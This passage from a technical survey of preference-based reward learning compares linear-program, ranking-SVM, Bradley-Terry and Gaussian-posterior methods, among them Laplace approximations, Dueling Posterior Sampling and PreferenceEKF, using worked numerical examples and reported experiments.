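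All of this assumes that the easier problem has nearly the same solution as the original, but in the running example with two features, the two solutions are not close.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The linear program comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Many rewards are consistent with the same expert behaviour, so Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible.

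Their version for small environments gives each state its own reward and assumes that the dynamics are known. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the program requires the expert's action to be at least as good as any other in every state. It maximises the gap between the expert's action and the best alternative, summed over all states. Because the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, the program also needs a bound on the size of each reward. An optional penalty on the rewards' absolute values pushes many of them to zero.

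Zhu and colleagues tested this on a 16 × 16 grid. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and the best policy under it chose the right action in 94% of the states. These are good results, but the program was given the expert's complete optimal policy, which contains far more information than a few dozen comparisons.

For larger environments, Ng and Russell made the reward linear in features and softened the requirement that the expert be optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the reason: there may be no weight vector under which the expert's policy is optimal. In the notation of Wirth and colleagues, with π* for the expert's policy and πᵢ for the alternatives, the program is

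maximise Σᵢ c(w · (ψ(π*) − ψ(πᵢ))) subject to −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every feature j

where c(x) = x if x > 0, and c(x) = 2x otherwise

Here ψ(π) is the expected feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces. An alternative policy that scores below the expert adds its margin to the objective, and one that scores above the expert subtracts twice its margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a loop that solves this program for w, finds the best policy for the resulting reward, adds that policy to the list of alternatives, and repeats.

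Wirth and colleagues kept the program and replaced the policies with the trajectories that a person has compared:

maximise Σₖ c(dₖ) subject to −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every feature j

The 1 in the bounds is arbitrary, since the length of w doesn't affect the ranking.

The substitution looks minor, but it changes what the sum measures. In Ng and Russell's program, the expert is on the winning side of every term. In preference data, a trajectory can win one comparison and lose the next. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, and w agrees with both answers, the two terms add up to

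(U(A) − U(B)) + (U(B) − U(C)) = U(A) − U(C)

and B drops out. As long as both preferences hold, the objective doesn't depend on where B lies between A and C. Chains like this are common in the 2016 system, which compares new trajectories with the current best ones and replaces those that lose.

### Writing it as a standard linear program

The function c has a kink at zero, so the objective isn't linear yet. But c(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x. For x = 3 the smaller value is 3, and for x = −3 it is −6. This makes it possible to introduce one extra variable tₖ per preference and write

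maximise t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

subject to tₖ ≤ dₖ and tₖ ≤ 2dₖ for every preference k, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every feature j

Since the program maximises the sum, each tₖ rises to the lower of its two limits, which is c(dₖ). Every constraint is linear because each dₖ = w · xₖ is linear in w. This formulation works because the objective penalises violations at a higher rate than it rewards margins. If the rate for violations were lower than 1, c would be the larger of two linear functions, and an LP could not maximise it.

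With D features and n preferences, the program has D + n variables, 2n constraints and 2D simple bounds. For 700 features and 40 comparisons, that's 740 variables, 80 constraints and 1,400 bounds, which is small for a modern solver.

Unlike the Bayesian formulation, the LP has no prior, noise model, steepness parameter or measure of spread. Without a noise model, a utility difference of 3 doesn't correspond to any probability that the person prefers the first trajectory.

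### A perfect fit that the LP misses

In the running example, the feature differences are x₁ = (5, 1) and x₂ = (−1, 0.5). Increasing w₂ raises both preference differences, so the solution has w₂ = 1. This leaves

d₁ = 5w₁ + 1 and d₂ = 0.5 − w₁

When w₁ increases by 0.1, d₁ grows by 0.5 and d₂ shrinks by 0.1. While both preferences hold, the objective therefore rises by 0.4. Beyond w₁ = 0.5 the second preference fails and its losses count double, but the objective still rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. So w₁ goes to its bound, and the LP returns w = (1, 1), with d₁ = 6, d₂ = −0.5 and an objective of 6 − 1 = 5.

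This w gets the second preference wrong, although (0.4, 1) gets both right. The objective at (0.4, 1) is only 3 + 0.1 = 3.1. This w is the correct solution to the LP because the objective rewards the total margin, so a large margin on one preference can outweigh a small violation of another.

Each weight takes the sign of the matching entry in the sum of the feature differences, with satisfied preferences counted once and violated ones twice. Here the sum is (5, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0.5) = (3, 2), so both weights go to +1. A violated preference therefore never has more than twice the influence of a satisfied one with feature differences of the same size, no matter how large the satisfied one's margin is. In the example, the first comparison's difference in feature 1 is five times as large as the second's, so it outweighs the second even though the second counts twice.

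No penalty rate, however high, makes the second preference hold strictly, because whenever both preferences hold, increasing w₁ still raises the total. For example, if violations counted six times instead of twice, the LP would return (0.5, 1), where d₂ is exactly zero, which still counts as a mistake.

Changing units does help. With the rescaled differences from the Bayesian example, (0.5, 1) and (−0.1, 0.5), the LP again returns (1, 1), which now fits both answers, with d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = 0.4. The absence of tuning parameters is a little misleading, because the designer's choice of feature scales influences the inferred reward, somewhat as a prior does in the Bayesian formulation.

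The solution in the example sits at a corner of the square of allowed weights, which is typical because many LP solvers, including the simplex method, return a vertex of the feasible region. At a vertex of this program, the number of weights strictly between −1 and 1 can't exceed the number of preferences that are exact ties. With 700 features and 40 comparisons, at least 660 weights must be at +1 or −1. A feature that barely differed between the compared trajectories can get the same weight as one that differed a lot. If a feature never differed, its weight has no effect on the objective, but the solver may still set it to +1 or −1. A learner that uses the posterior mean ignores such a feature, but one that uses the LP's weights may pursue it as if the person wanted it.

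### When answers conflict

The double penalty matters when answers contradict each other. In the earlier cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If margins and violations counted equally, every w would have an objective of zero and the LP could return any of them. With the double penalty, any w that separates the three trajectories has a negative objective, so the best solution gives all three the same utility, as the posterior mean did.

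The same penalty means that the LP favours an option only if more than two thirds of the answers do. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 of them prefer A. Giving A an advantage of d adds 60d to the objective and subtracts 2 × 40d, for a net loss of 20d, so the LP makes A and B equal. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) states that, in general, minimising a convex loss leads to the majority's choice only if the loss is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The LP's loss has a kink at zero, so it fails this condition. Although such caution may be welcome when the vote is close, the threshold comes from the arbitrary factor of 2 and doesn't depend on the number of answers, so the LP also treats 6,000 votes out of 10,000 as a tie.

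Another option is to make every preference a hard constraint. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, require the error on each comparison to stay within a limit ε and keep every reward that meets this requirement. In the running example with ε = 0 and w₂ = 1, the set contains every w₁ from −0.2 to 0.5. Solving linear programs then gives the smallest and largest utility difference for any new pair, but no probabilities within that range. Unless ε is positive, a single pair of contradictory answers rules out every reward that gives the two trajectories different utilities. Kim and colleagues warn that conflicting answers can push the reward to zero, so one has to choose ε carefully.

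They argue that their approach is more robust than maximum likelihood because it doesn't assume a model of human error. In their example, people who never make mistakes rank three options a₃ over a₂ over a₁, and the data contain more than about 40 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ for every comparison of a₂ with a₃. Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood with a bound on the length of w then ranks a₂ highest, because a large utility for a₂ improves the fit to the many comparisons with a₁. The hard constraints put a₃ first because one comparison of a₂ with a₃ is enough to enforce their order, which is also why a single wrong answer can distort the result so much. The 2016 LP would give a₁ a utility of −1 and both a₂ and a₃ a utility of 1, so it would not identify the best option either. The success therefore comes from the hard constraints rather than from linear programming as such.

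### The ranking support vector machine

The ranking support vector machine (SVM) addresses the LP's main fault by giving no credit for margins beyond a fixed size. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, used the clicks recorded in query logs to learn how to order search results. *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* (2010) describes the method as a convex replacement for counting the pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order. Its loss for a single preference, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − d). The ranking SVM minimises

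½‖w‖² + C Σₖ max(0, 1 − dₖ)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and C sets how much the fit matters relative to short weights. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is convex, and solvers can find its optimum exactly. The optimum is also unique, which the LP's need not be.

Once d reaches 1, a preference has no further effect, so it can't pull w away from a preference whose d is still below 1. For C = 1, the solution in the example is (0.06, 0.71), which fits both answers, with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.30. The term ½‖w‖² replaces the bounds on the individual weights and removes the tendency towards corner solutions. It makes w a weighted sum of the feature differences xₖ, so a feature that never differed gets a weight of exactly zero, as it does in the posterior mean.

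The drawback of the ranking SVM is that it adds a setting, C. If C is below about 0.37, the short-weight term dominates and the ranking SVM gets the second preference wrong, just like the LP. Between 0.37 and 1.43, it fits both preferences and gives feature 1 a positive weight. Above 1.43, it still fits both, but the weight on feature 1 is negative, and from about 2.5 the solution stays at (−0.14, 1.71). The noise-free posterior gave a 70% probability that this weight is positive, whereas the ranking SVM gives only one sign, which depends on C.

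Scale can also be a problem. A full ranking of 10,000 documents implies about 50 million pairs, and *Active Sampling of Pairs and Points for Large-scale Linear Bipartite Ranking* (2017) notes that a naive quadratic-programming algorithm handles the ranking SVM's problem poorly. When a person makes comparisons one at a time, each comparison adds only one pair. Several early preference-based reinforcement learning systems, including APRIL, used the hinge loss. APRIL also chooses which comparisons to request.

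### Maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes the observed answers most probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this w minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−dₖ)). If some w fits every answer, no finite w minimises the sum, so one adds a penalty on the length of w or stops the optimisation early. With a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2σ²), the minimiser is the peak of the Bayesian posterior under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ.

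*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers convert a language model into a reward model, often by adding a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into one number. The standard recipe applies the loss only to the output at the response's last token and discards the other outputs, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The linear layer's weights correspond to w, and the hidden state is the feature vector. If the developer trains only this layer, the problem is convex and has the same guarantees as the ranking SVM. Usually the developer trains the rest of the network too, which makes the problem nonconvex. Nobody solves that problem exactly, so the argument for solving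 an easier problem exactly no longer applies.

The table compares these losses at four preference differences, following a similar list in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. For a fair comparison, the last column uses the LP's bounds of −1 and 1 on each weight for every loss, with no other penalty.

| Loss | Formula | d = −3 | d = −0.1 | d = 0.1 | d = 3 | Best w in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
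| 0-1 | 1 if d ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | any in the version space |
| 2016 linear program | −2d if d ≤ 0, otherwise −d | 6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −3 | (1, 1) |
| Hinge (ranking SVM) | max(0, 1 − d) | 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Bradley-Terry | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 3.05 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.05 | (0.27, 1) |
| Gaussian curve | −log Φ(d) | 6.61 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.001 | (0.12, 1) |

Only the LP gets an answer wrong, and it is also the only method whose loss keeps falling at the same rate as d grows. The survey gives this as the reason for sigmoid losses, which limit the effect of large utility differences. But a linear program can also produce the hinge row, because max(0, 1 − d) is piecewise linear and can be rewritten in the same way as c, with exactly as many variables and constraints as the 2016 program. So the mistake in the example comes from the choice of loss, and a designer could avoid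 it without giving up linear programming. The hinge loss does require choosing a margin. If the features are so small that no preference difference can reach 1, the hinge loss is linear over the whole range and again rewards only the total margin.

The slope of a loss determines how strongly a preference pulls on w. At the LP's solution (1, 1), the LP loss has a slope of 1 for the first preference, which is satisfied, and 2 for the second, which is violated. The Bradley-Terry slopes are 0.0025 and 0.62, so the violated preference pulls about 250 times as hard as the satisfied one and brings w₁ back down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the effect in language-model training, where the gradient vanishes for pairs that the model already ranks with confidence. According to the paper, the gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores, but by the formula they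 are even larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Both alternatives also follow the majority, whatever its size. When 60 of 100 people prefer A, the hinge loss gives A an advantage of 1, the same as it would if 90 did. Bradley-Terry gives A an advantage of log(60/40) = 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% probability of preferring A. Of the three methods, only Bradley-Terry recovers how divided the answers were, and only it gives a probability for the next answer.

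Some developers give clear preferences more weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version that multiplies a pair's Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much better the chosen response is. The linear program also gives some comparisons more influence than others, but it does so according to how much the features differ, which may have little to do with how strongly the person felt.

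None of these changes produces a measure of uncertainty, and a length penalty can bring back the LP's mistake. With σ = 1, the Bradley-Terry estimate in the example is (0.26, 0.41), which gets the second preference wrong by 0.05. With σ = 2, it is (0.22, 1.19), which fits both answers. As σ grows further, the estimate's direction approaches that of the ranking SVM's (−0.14, 1.71), so the weight on feature 1 eventually turns negative here too. Bradley-Terry's probabilities describe how reliably a person with exactly these weights would answer, but they don't include the possibility that the weights are wrong, which is the larger source of error after two comparisons.

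## Gaussian posteriors over linear features

The Bradley-Terry estimate with a penalty on the length of w is the peak of a Bayesian posterior. The curvature of the loss around that peak shows how far w could move before it fitted the answers noticeably worse, which the estimate alone doesn't show. The answers constrain w more tightly in directions where the loss rises more steeply. One can therefore keep the point estimate and use the curvature to set the width of a Gaussian around it.

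A Gaussian posterior is a compromise between the two 2016 formulations, because it gives a distribution over w but needs no Markov chain. A vector of D numbers gives the centre of the distribution, and a D × D matrix gives its spread. The limitation is that the distribution always has a single peak and is symmetrical around it. This shape suits the Bradley-Terry posterior better than the 2016 posterior, which can have several peaks.

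### The Laplace approximation

Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry posterior is

L(w) = Σₖ log(1 + exp(−dₖ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ = 1/σ² is the precision of the Gaussian prior. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, derive the Laplace approximation for reward models in three steps:

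1. Minimise L to find the peak ŵ.
2. Replace L near the peak by its second-order Taylor expansion, L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives at ŵ. The first-order term vanishes because the slope at a minimum is zero.
3. Take exp(−L) to get back to a probability density. The result is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance matrix H⁻¹.

For a linear utility, H has a simple form. If p is the probability that the model gives to an observed answer, the second derivative of log(1 + exp(−d)) with respect to d is p(1 − p). Since d = w · x, each comparison contributes this number times the matrix xxᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th feature differences:

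H = λI + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) xₖxₖᵀ

The weight p(1 − p) is ¼ when the model gives both answers equal probability, and it approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. A small change in w hardly alters a confident prediction, so an answer the model predicted with confidence provides little information about the exact value of w.

The utility of a trajectory with features z then has a Gaussian distribution too, with mean ŵ · z and standard deviation

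u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

In the running example, the feature differences are x₁ = (5, 1) and x₂ = (−1, 0.5). With λ = 1, the peak is (0.26, 0.41), and the model gives the two answers probabilities of 85% and 49%. Their weights are therefore 0.13 and 0.25, and

H = [[4.51, 0.53], [0.53, 1.19]]

Both weights in w had a standard deviation of 1 before the person answered. After the two answers, the standard deviation is 0.48 for w₁ and 0.94 for w₂, so the uncertainty has roughly halved for w₁ and barely changed for w₂. The approximation gives a 70% probability that w₁ is positive.

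Integrating the exact posterior numerically gives 79%. The exact standard deviation of w₁ is 0.58. Its mean is 0.47, well above the peak at 0.26, because the posterior has a longer tail on the positive side. A Gaussian centred on the peak misses both the tail and the shift in the mean. The error usually shrinks as answers accumulate, so it tends to be largest when comparisons are scarce, which is also when the uncertainty matters most. Novoseller (2021), in *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, saw the same problem in a model with three weights and a prior that limited w to length 1 or less. With few answers, samples from the Laplace approximation were visibly different from MCMC samples. In another case, where the true w was close to the limit, the Laplace samples also exceeded it.

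### Dropping the weights

Each new answer moves the peak, which changes every p and therefore every term in H. A system that learns from one comparison at a time has to go back over all its data after each answer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for evaluating uncertainty estimates in reward models, avoids this by leaving out the weights:

H = λI + Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ

It credits the shortcut to *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), although the theoretical version of that paper's algorithm keeps the weights.

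Without weights, a new comparison adds one term to H and leaves the others alone. The covariance matrix C = H⁻¹ doesn't need a fresh inversion either, because the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new one directly:

C_new = C − (Cx)(Cx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀCx)

This is a rank-one update, which changes the matrix by a multiple of a vector times its own transpose. It takes about D² operations regardless of how many comparisons came before, whereas inverting H from scratch takes about D³.

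In the example, C starts as the identity matrix. The first comparison reduces the standard deviations from 1 to 0.27 for w₁ and 0.98 for w₂. After the second,

H = [[27, 4.5], [4.5, 2.25]] and C = [[0.056, −0.111], [−0.111, 0.667]]

so the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.82. The first comparison involved a large difference in feature 1, which is why w₁ is now much better known than w₂.

None of these numbers depend on what the person answered. Reversing an answer turns x into −x, which leaves xxᵀ unchanged, so H depends only on which comparisons the system asked. This helps with active querying, because the system can compute how much a question will shrink the spread before asking it. But contradictory answers also reduce the spread as much as consistent ones. If 100 people compare the same two trajectories, H is the same whether they split 60 to 40 or all agree. The weighted formula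 gives very different results for the two cases. A 60-40 split determines the utility difference quite precisely, because the difference must be close to 0.41 to produce that split. A unanimous vote shows which trajectory is better, but the utility difference could be 5 or 50, so its size remains much more uncertain.

Dropping the weights also makes the spread too small. Because the weights are at most ¼, the unweighted formula overstates the information in every comparison at least fourfold, and where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is at most half its correct value. In the example, the probability that w₁ is positive rises from 70% to 86%. *RewardUQ* multiplies u(z) by a constant β when it computes confidence bounds. A suitable β can correct the average spread, but no constant can restore the distinction between comparisons whose outcomes were uncertain and those whose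 outcomes were nearly certain.

### The spread of a difference

For comparisons, the spread of a difference in utility is usually more useful than the spread of a single utility. The same formula gives this spread when z is the difference between two feature vectors. In the second comparison of the example, the unweighted matrix gives standard deviations of 1.00 and 0.82 for the two runs' utilities but only 0.58 for their difference, because many errors in w shift both utilities by similar amounts and largely cancel. *RewardUQ* instead bounds each response's reward separately, then subtracts the lower bound of one from the upper bound of the other. For this pair, that makes the interval about three times as wide as the one calculated from the posterior.

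*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the difference formula to a response's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline for the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. The paper's method considers every w within a fixed distance of the estimate, so it treats all directions as equally uncertain, whereas the Gaussian posterior allows larger errors in directions that the comparisons have hardly tested.

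H is also useful without a prior. Das and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the features and weights are bounded, the true w lies with high probability inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The weighted H determines the ellipsoid's shape, and each comparison narrows it along that comparison's feature difference. The radius grows roughly with √D because the guarantee covers all directions at once, so with hundreds of features the ellipsoid is much wider in any single direction than the usual two standard deviations.

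### A Gaussian for the last layer of a network

If a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear reward layer on top, the last hidden state is the feature vector and everything above applies unchanged.

Cercola and colleagues give three reasons for not extending the Gaussian to the whole network. Computing H takes a full pass over a growing data set, and storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters. H may also be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so H⁻¹ isn't a valid covariance matrix. These problems aren't serious for the last layer. Their last layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, and H is always positive definite with a linear layer and λ > 0.

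The last-layer method also avoids the main computational burden of a Gaussian process, whose matrices grow with the number of comparisons. In Cercola and colleagues' test on a standard 10-dimensional optimisation problem, the Gaussian-process baseline ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method used its full budget of 4,000.

Like the earlier posteriors, this one takes the features as given. If the network maps a good response and a bad one to the same hidden state, the posterior assigns probability 1 to their rewards being equal, and no number of comparisons will change that. Feature quality therefore matters a lot. In the *RewardUQ* comparison, methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a network already trained as a reward model.

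### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Gaussian posteriors can also drive a complete reinforcement learning system. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for environments with a finite number S of states and A of actions. A trajectory's features are the number of times it visits each combination of state and action. The weight vector therefore has S × A entries, one reward for each combination. The system also has to learn how actions change the state, and it keeps a second posterior for that. Each round has four steps:

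1. Draw one set of rewards and one set of environment dynamics from the posteriors, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Repeat this with fresh draws to get a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask the person which trajectory was better.
4. Update both posteriors.

When the posteriors are wide, the two draws often lead to different policies, so the system explores. As the posteriors narrow, both policies approach the best one, and the system explores less without needing a preset schedule.

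For the rewards, Novoseller and colleagues use Bayesian linear regression, which treats each answer as if it were a measured utility difference of ½. The estimate is

ŵ = ½ M⁻¹ Σₖ xₖ, where M = λI + Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ

M is the same as the unweighted H. The estimate also has an exact formula, so it needs no optimisation. In the running example, the estimate is (0.03, 0.28), which gives preference differences of 0.42 and 0.11 and so fits both answers. Regression penalises margins above ½ as well as those below it, so unlike the 2016 linear program, it doesn't favour ever larger margins.

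The matching model of human error sets the probability of preferring one trajectory over the other to ½ plus its advantage in utility. This requires all utility differences to stay between −½ and ½. Novoseller points out in the later thesis that even then the Gaussian isn't the exact posterior, because an answer can take only two values and so its noise isn't Gaussian.

Novoseller and colleagues sample from a wider distribution, N(ŵ, β²M⁻¹), where β grows slowly as comparisons accumulate. They chose β so that, with probability 1 − δ, the true rewards always lie within an ellipsoid around the estimate. In the example, β is 4.1 with δ = 0.05, the standard noise bound of 1 and a limit of 1 on the length of w. The standard deviations become 0.97 and 3.4, so the distribution extends far beyond the values w is allowed to take.

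The experiments tested Dueling Posterior Sampling in three kinds of simulated environment, with 100 runs for each setting. RiverSwim has six states and two actions, and an easily found policy with a small reward can keep a learner from discovering a much better one. The random environments have 10 states and 5 actions. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program generated the preferences by comparing true total rewards, with various amounts of noise. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a similar algorithm that saw the true reward at every step. Versions with Gaussian processes often did better than those with linear regression. In RiverSwim, most versions did best with slightly noisy preferences, because the noise helped them leave the mediocre policy.

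The paper also gives a regret guarantee. Regret is the total reward that the system loses by not following the best policy from the start. Over T steps, the paper's bound on expected regret grows in the long run as

S√(2AT log A)

which for RiverSwim is about 10√T. The average loss per step then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee assumes the linear error model, and it describes only the long run, so it doesn't limit the regret after any particular number of comparisons.

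Standard proofs for this type of algorithm don't work with preferences because they assume that the algorithm learns from everything it tries. A comparison only gives information about the difference between two trajectories, but both trajectories add to the regret. The 2019 proof instead uses the information ratio, the square of the expected regret in a round divided by the information that the round provides about the best policy. The total information is finite, so if the ratio stays below some limit, regret can't keep growing at a constant rate.

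Novoseller's thesis weakens this result by presenting the limit on the information ratio as a conjecture based on simulations. In 680 simulated reinforcement learning runs, the estimated ratio stayed well below the number of state-action pairs. The thesis also explains that the link between the ratio and regret requires an exact posterior, and that the widening factor β breaks this link by continually adding uncertainty. The growth rate of the regret is therefore better regarded as a well-supported conjecture than a theorem. Novoseller still proves, under similar assumptions, that the probability of choosing the best policy approaches 1.

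### PreferenceEKF

Freezing all but the last layer is a drastic way to reduce the number of uncertain parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead let all layers of a reward network vary, but only in 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's parameters as

θ = θ* + Az

where θ* is a starting point, A is a fixed matrix, and z is a vector of 200 numbers with a Gaussian distribution. Most of their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between these two layers alone have 4,096 weights, and a covariance matrix for them would have nearly 17 million entries. The one for z has 40,000.

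To choose the directions, the method first trains the network by gradient descent on eight labelled comparisons. It saves 200 snapshots of the parameters during training and takes the main directions in which they vary, on the assumption that training moves the parameters along the directions that matter for the task. Random directions do as well or better if there are enough of them, and they don't require the initial eight comparisons.

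The name comes from the extended Kalman filter, a classic method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the object is z and the measurements are a person's answers. For each new comparison, the filter does the following:

1. Add a small amount to the variances in the covariance matrix Σ, which keeps the filter from becoming too certain to learn.
2. Compute the Bradley-Terry probability p of the observed answer at the current mean.
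3. Compute the gradient g of p with respect to z. This replaces the curved relation between z and p with a straight line.
4. Move the mean by Σg(1 − p)/(gᵀΣg + v), where v is the assumed noise variance of an answer.
5. Subtract (Σg)(Σg)ᵀ/(gᵀΣg + v) from Σ.

The last step is a rank-one update with g/√v in place of x. For a linear utility, g is p(1 − p)x. Setting v to p(1 − p), the true variance of a yes-or-no answer, would therefore give each comparison the same weight as in the Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik instead use a constant v of 0.07, which gives a comparison more than three times its Laplace weight when p is 50%. The filter therefore updates strongly on close calls and may become too confident about them.

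The filter never revisits earlier answers, which makes it fast but makes its result depend on the order of the answers. In the running example, with a standard Gaussian prior and v = 0.25, it ends at (0.21, 0.39) if the first comparison is processed first and at (0.35, 0.44) if the second is. The exact peak is (0.26, 0.41). PreferenceEKF reduces such errors by recomputing the straight-line approximation five times for each answer.

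Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. In each run, the system asked 60 questions after the initial eight comparisons. A program answered them from the true rewards, with roughly 5% to 15% mistakes. The study compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways to represent uncertainty in a network:

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks
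- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble
- a Laplace approximation over the whole network
- MCMC over the last layer

PreferenceEKF was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble and over 40 times as fast as last-layer MCMC. When the methods chose their own questions, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for MCMC. Most of the difference comes from how the methods update: PreferenceEKF learns only from the newest answer, while the others retrain on all the data every time. When Zhou and Biyik limited the others to a similar amount of computation per answer, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences. MCMC still learned them but remained slower.

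PreferenceEKF's speed didn't reduce its accuracy. The study scored each method by the probability it gave to held-out answers over the course of learning. PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation (p < 0.001 for each), and did about as well as last-layer MCMC (p = 0.064). It also did better when every method used only five sampled networks, so its advantage doesn't come only from averaging over more samples. But larger ensembles came close in a separate test of scaling. With five networks each, the typical probability of a correct prediction was 80% for PreferenceEKF and 60% for the ensemble. With 100 each, it was 77% for PreferenceEKF and 73% for the ensemble.

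Zhou and Biyik measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so it also improves when correct predictions are more confident. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-best Brier score, behind the ensemble. These results are weak evidence because they come from one walking task with three random seeds. Diagrams that pool all 12 tasks also show PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC as the best calibrated.

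Better uncertainty estimates didn't clearly bring the expected gains in choosing questions or training policies. Choosing questions for their expected information did not significantly outperform choosing them at random (p = 0.077), although it did help the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and MCMC. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods produced similar behaviour, so the less accurate reward models were good enough, at least in these tasks.

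The method is also sensitive to its three noise settings. With a wide prior and a small v, it overfits after a few questions, while with a narrow prior and a large v, it barely learns. With only 60 answers from a real person, it is hard to tune these settings on separate data.

No method did well on labels from human crowd workers, and none gained from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. That is plausible, but human answers may also differ from simulated ones in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On three tasks with real robot recordings, where every successful attempt counted as better than every failed one, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did best. With images as input, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as the ensemble, but here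 it varied only the network's final layers and relied on 150 initial comparisons. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of modern language models.

### Variational in-context reward models

Another approach puts the distribution on the probability that one response is better than another, instead of on the parameters. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a language model to compare a new pair of responses by the standard shown in example comparisons in its prompt. The model returns a utility and a confidence score for each response. The utilities give a Bradley-Terry probability μ that the first response is better, and the confidence scores give a concentration τ. These define a Beta distribution over that probability, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), so a larger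 τ means more certainty.

This is variational inference. The network learns to output an approximate posterior directly, without a separate inference procedure for each new person. Training rewards it for giving the observed answer a high probability and penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution. The penalty has a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt, so the network can be more confident when the prompt contains more examples.

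However, the confidence is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues prove that the ideal concentration for any single training pair is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples. With their preferred λ of 0.1, that is 12 for one example and 82 for eight, whatever the examples contain. A real network can't reach this ideal for every pair, so its confidence may still reflect how informative the examples are. Unlike the formula, the Laplace approximation depends on what the examples contain, so repeating one comparison ten times leaves every untested direction as uncertain as before.

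The method can adapt a reward model without retraining. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2% without any examples, so the method's main benefit is flexibility. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the adapted model predicted the reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed reward model cannot do.

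Hong and colleagues also reversed only a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its judgments. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 0.10. Without the penalty that keeps the model close to its prior, the gap was 0.25, about the same as for a Bradley-Terry model that read examples but had no Beta distribution. The improvement therefore came from the penalty, and the Beta distribution alone made little difference.

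## Computing costs and the 2016 head-to-head test

The methods described so far range from a solver that returns one weight vector to a Markov chain that returns 100,000. The amount of computation they need depends mainly on the number of features D, the number of comparisons n and, for sampling, the length of the chain. The number of multiplications is a rough measure of this, although run times also depend on how well the code is written.

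### What sampling costs

To evaluate the likelihood of a weight vector, a sampler needs all n preference differences, and each one takes D multiplications. The total is therefore

samples × likelihood evaluations per sample × n × D

The largest task in the 2016 test had 700 features and about 40 comparisons. The chain had 200,000 samples, including the 100,000 that Wirth and colleagues discarded. Even with one likelihood evaluation per sample, the chain requires about 200,000 × 40 × 700 = 5.6 billion multiplications.

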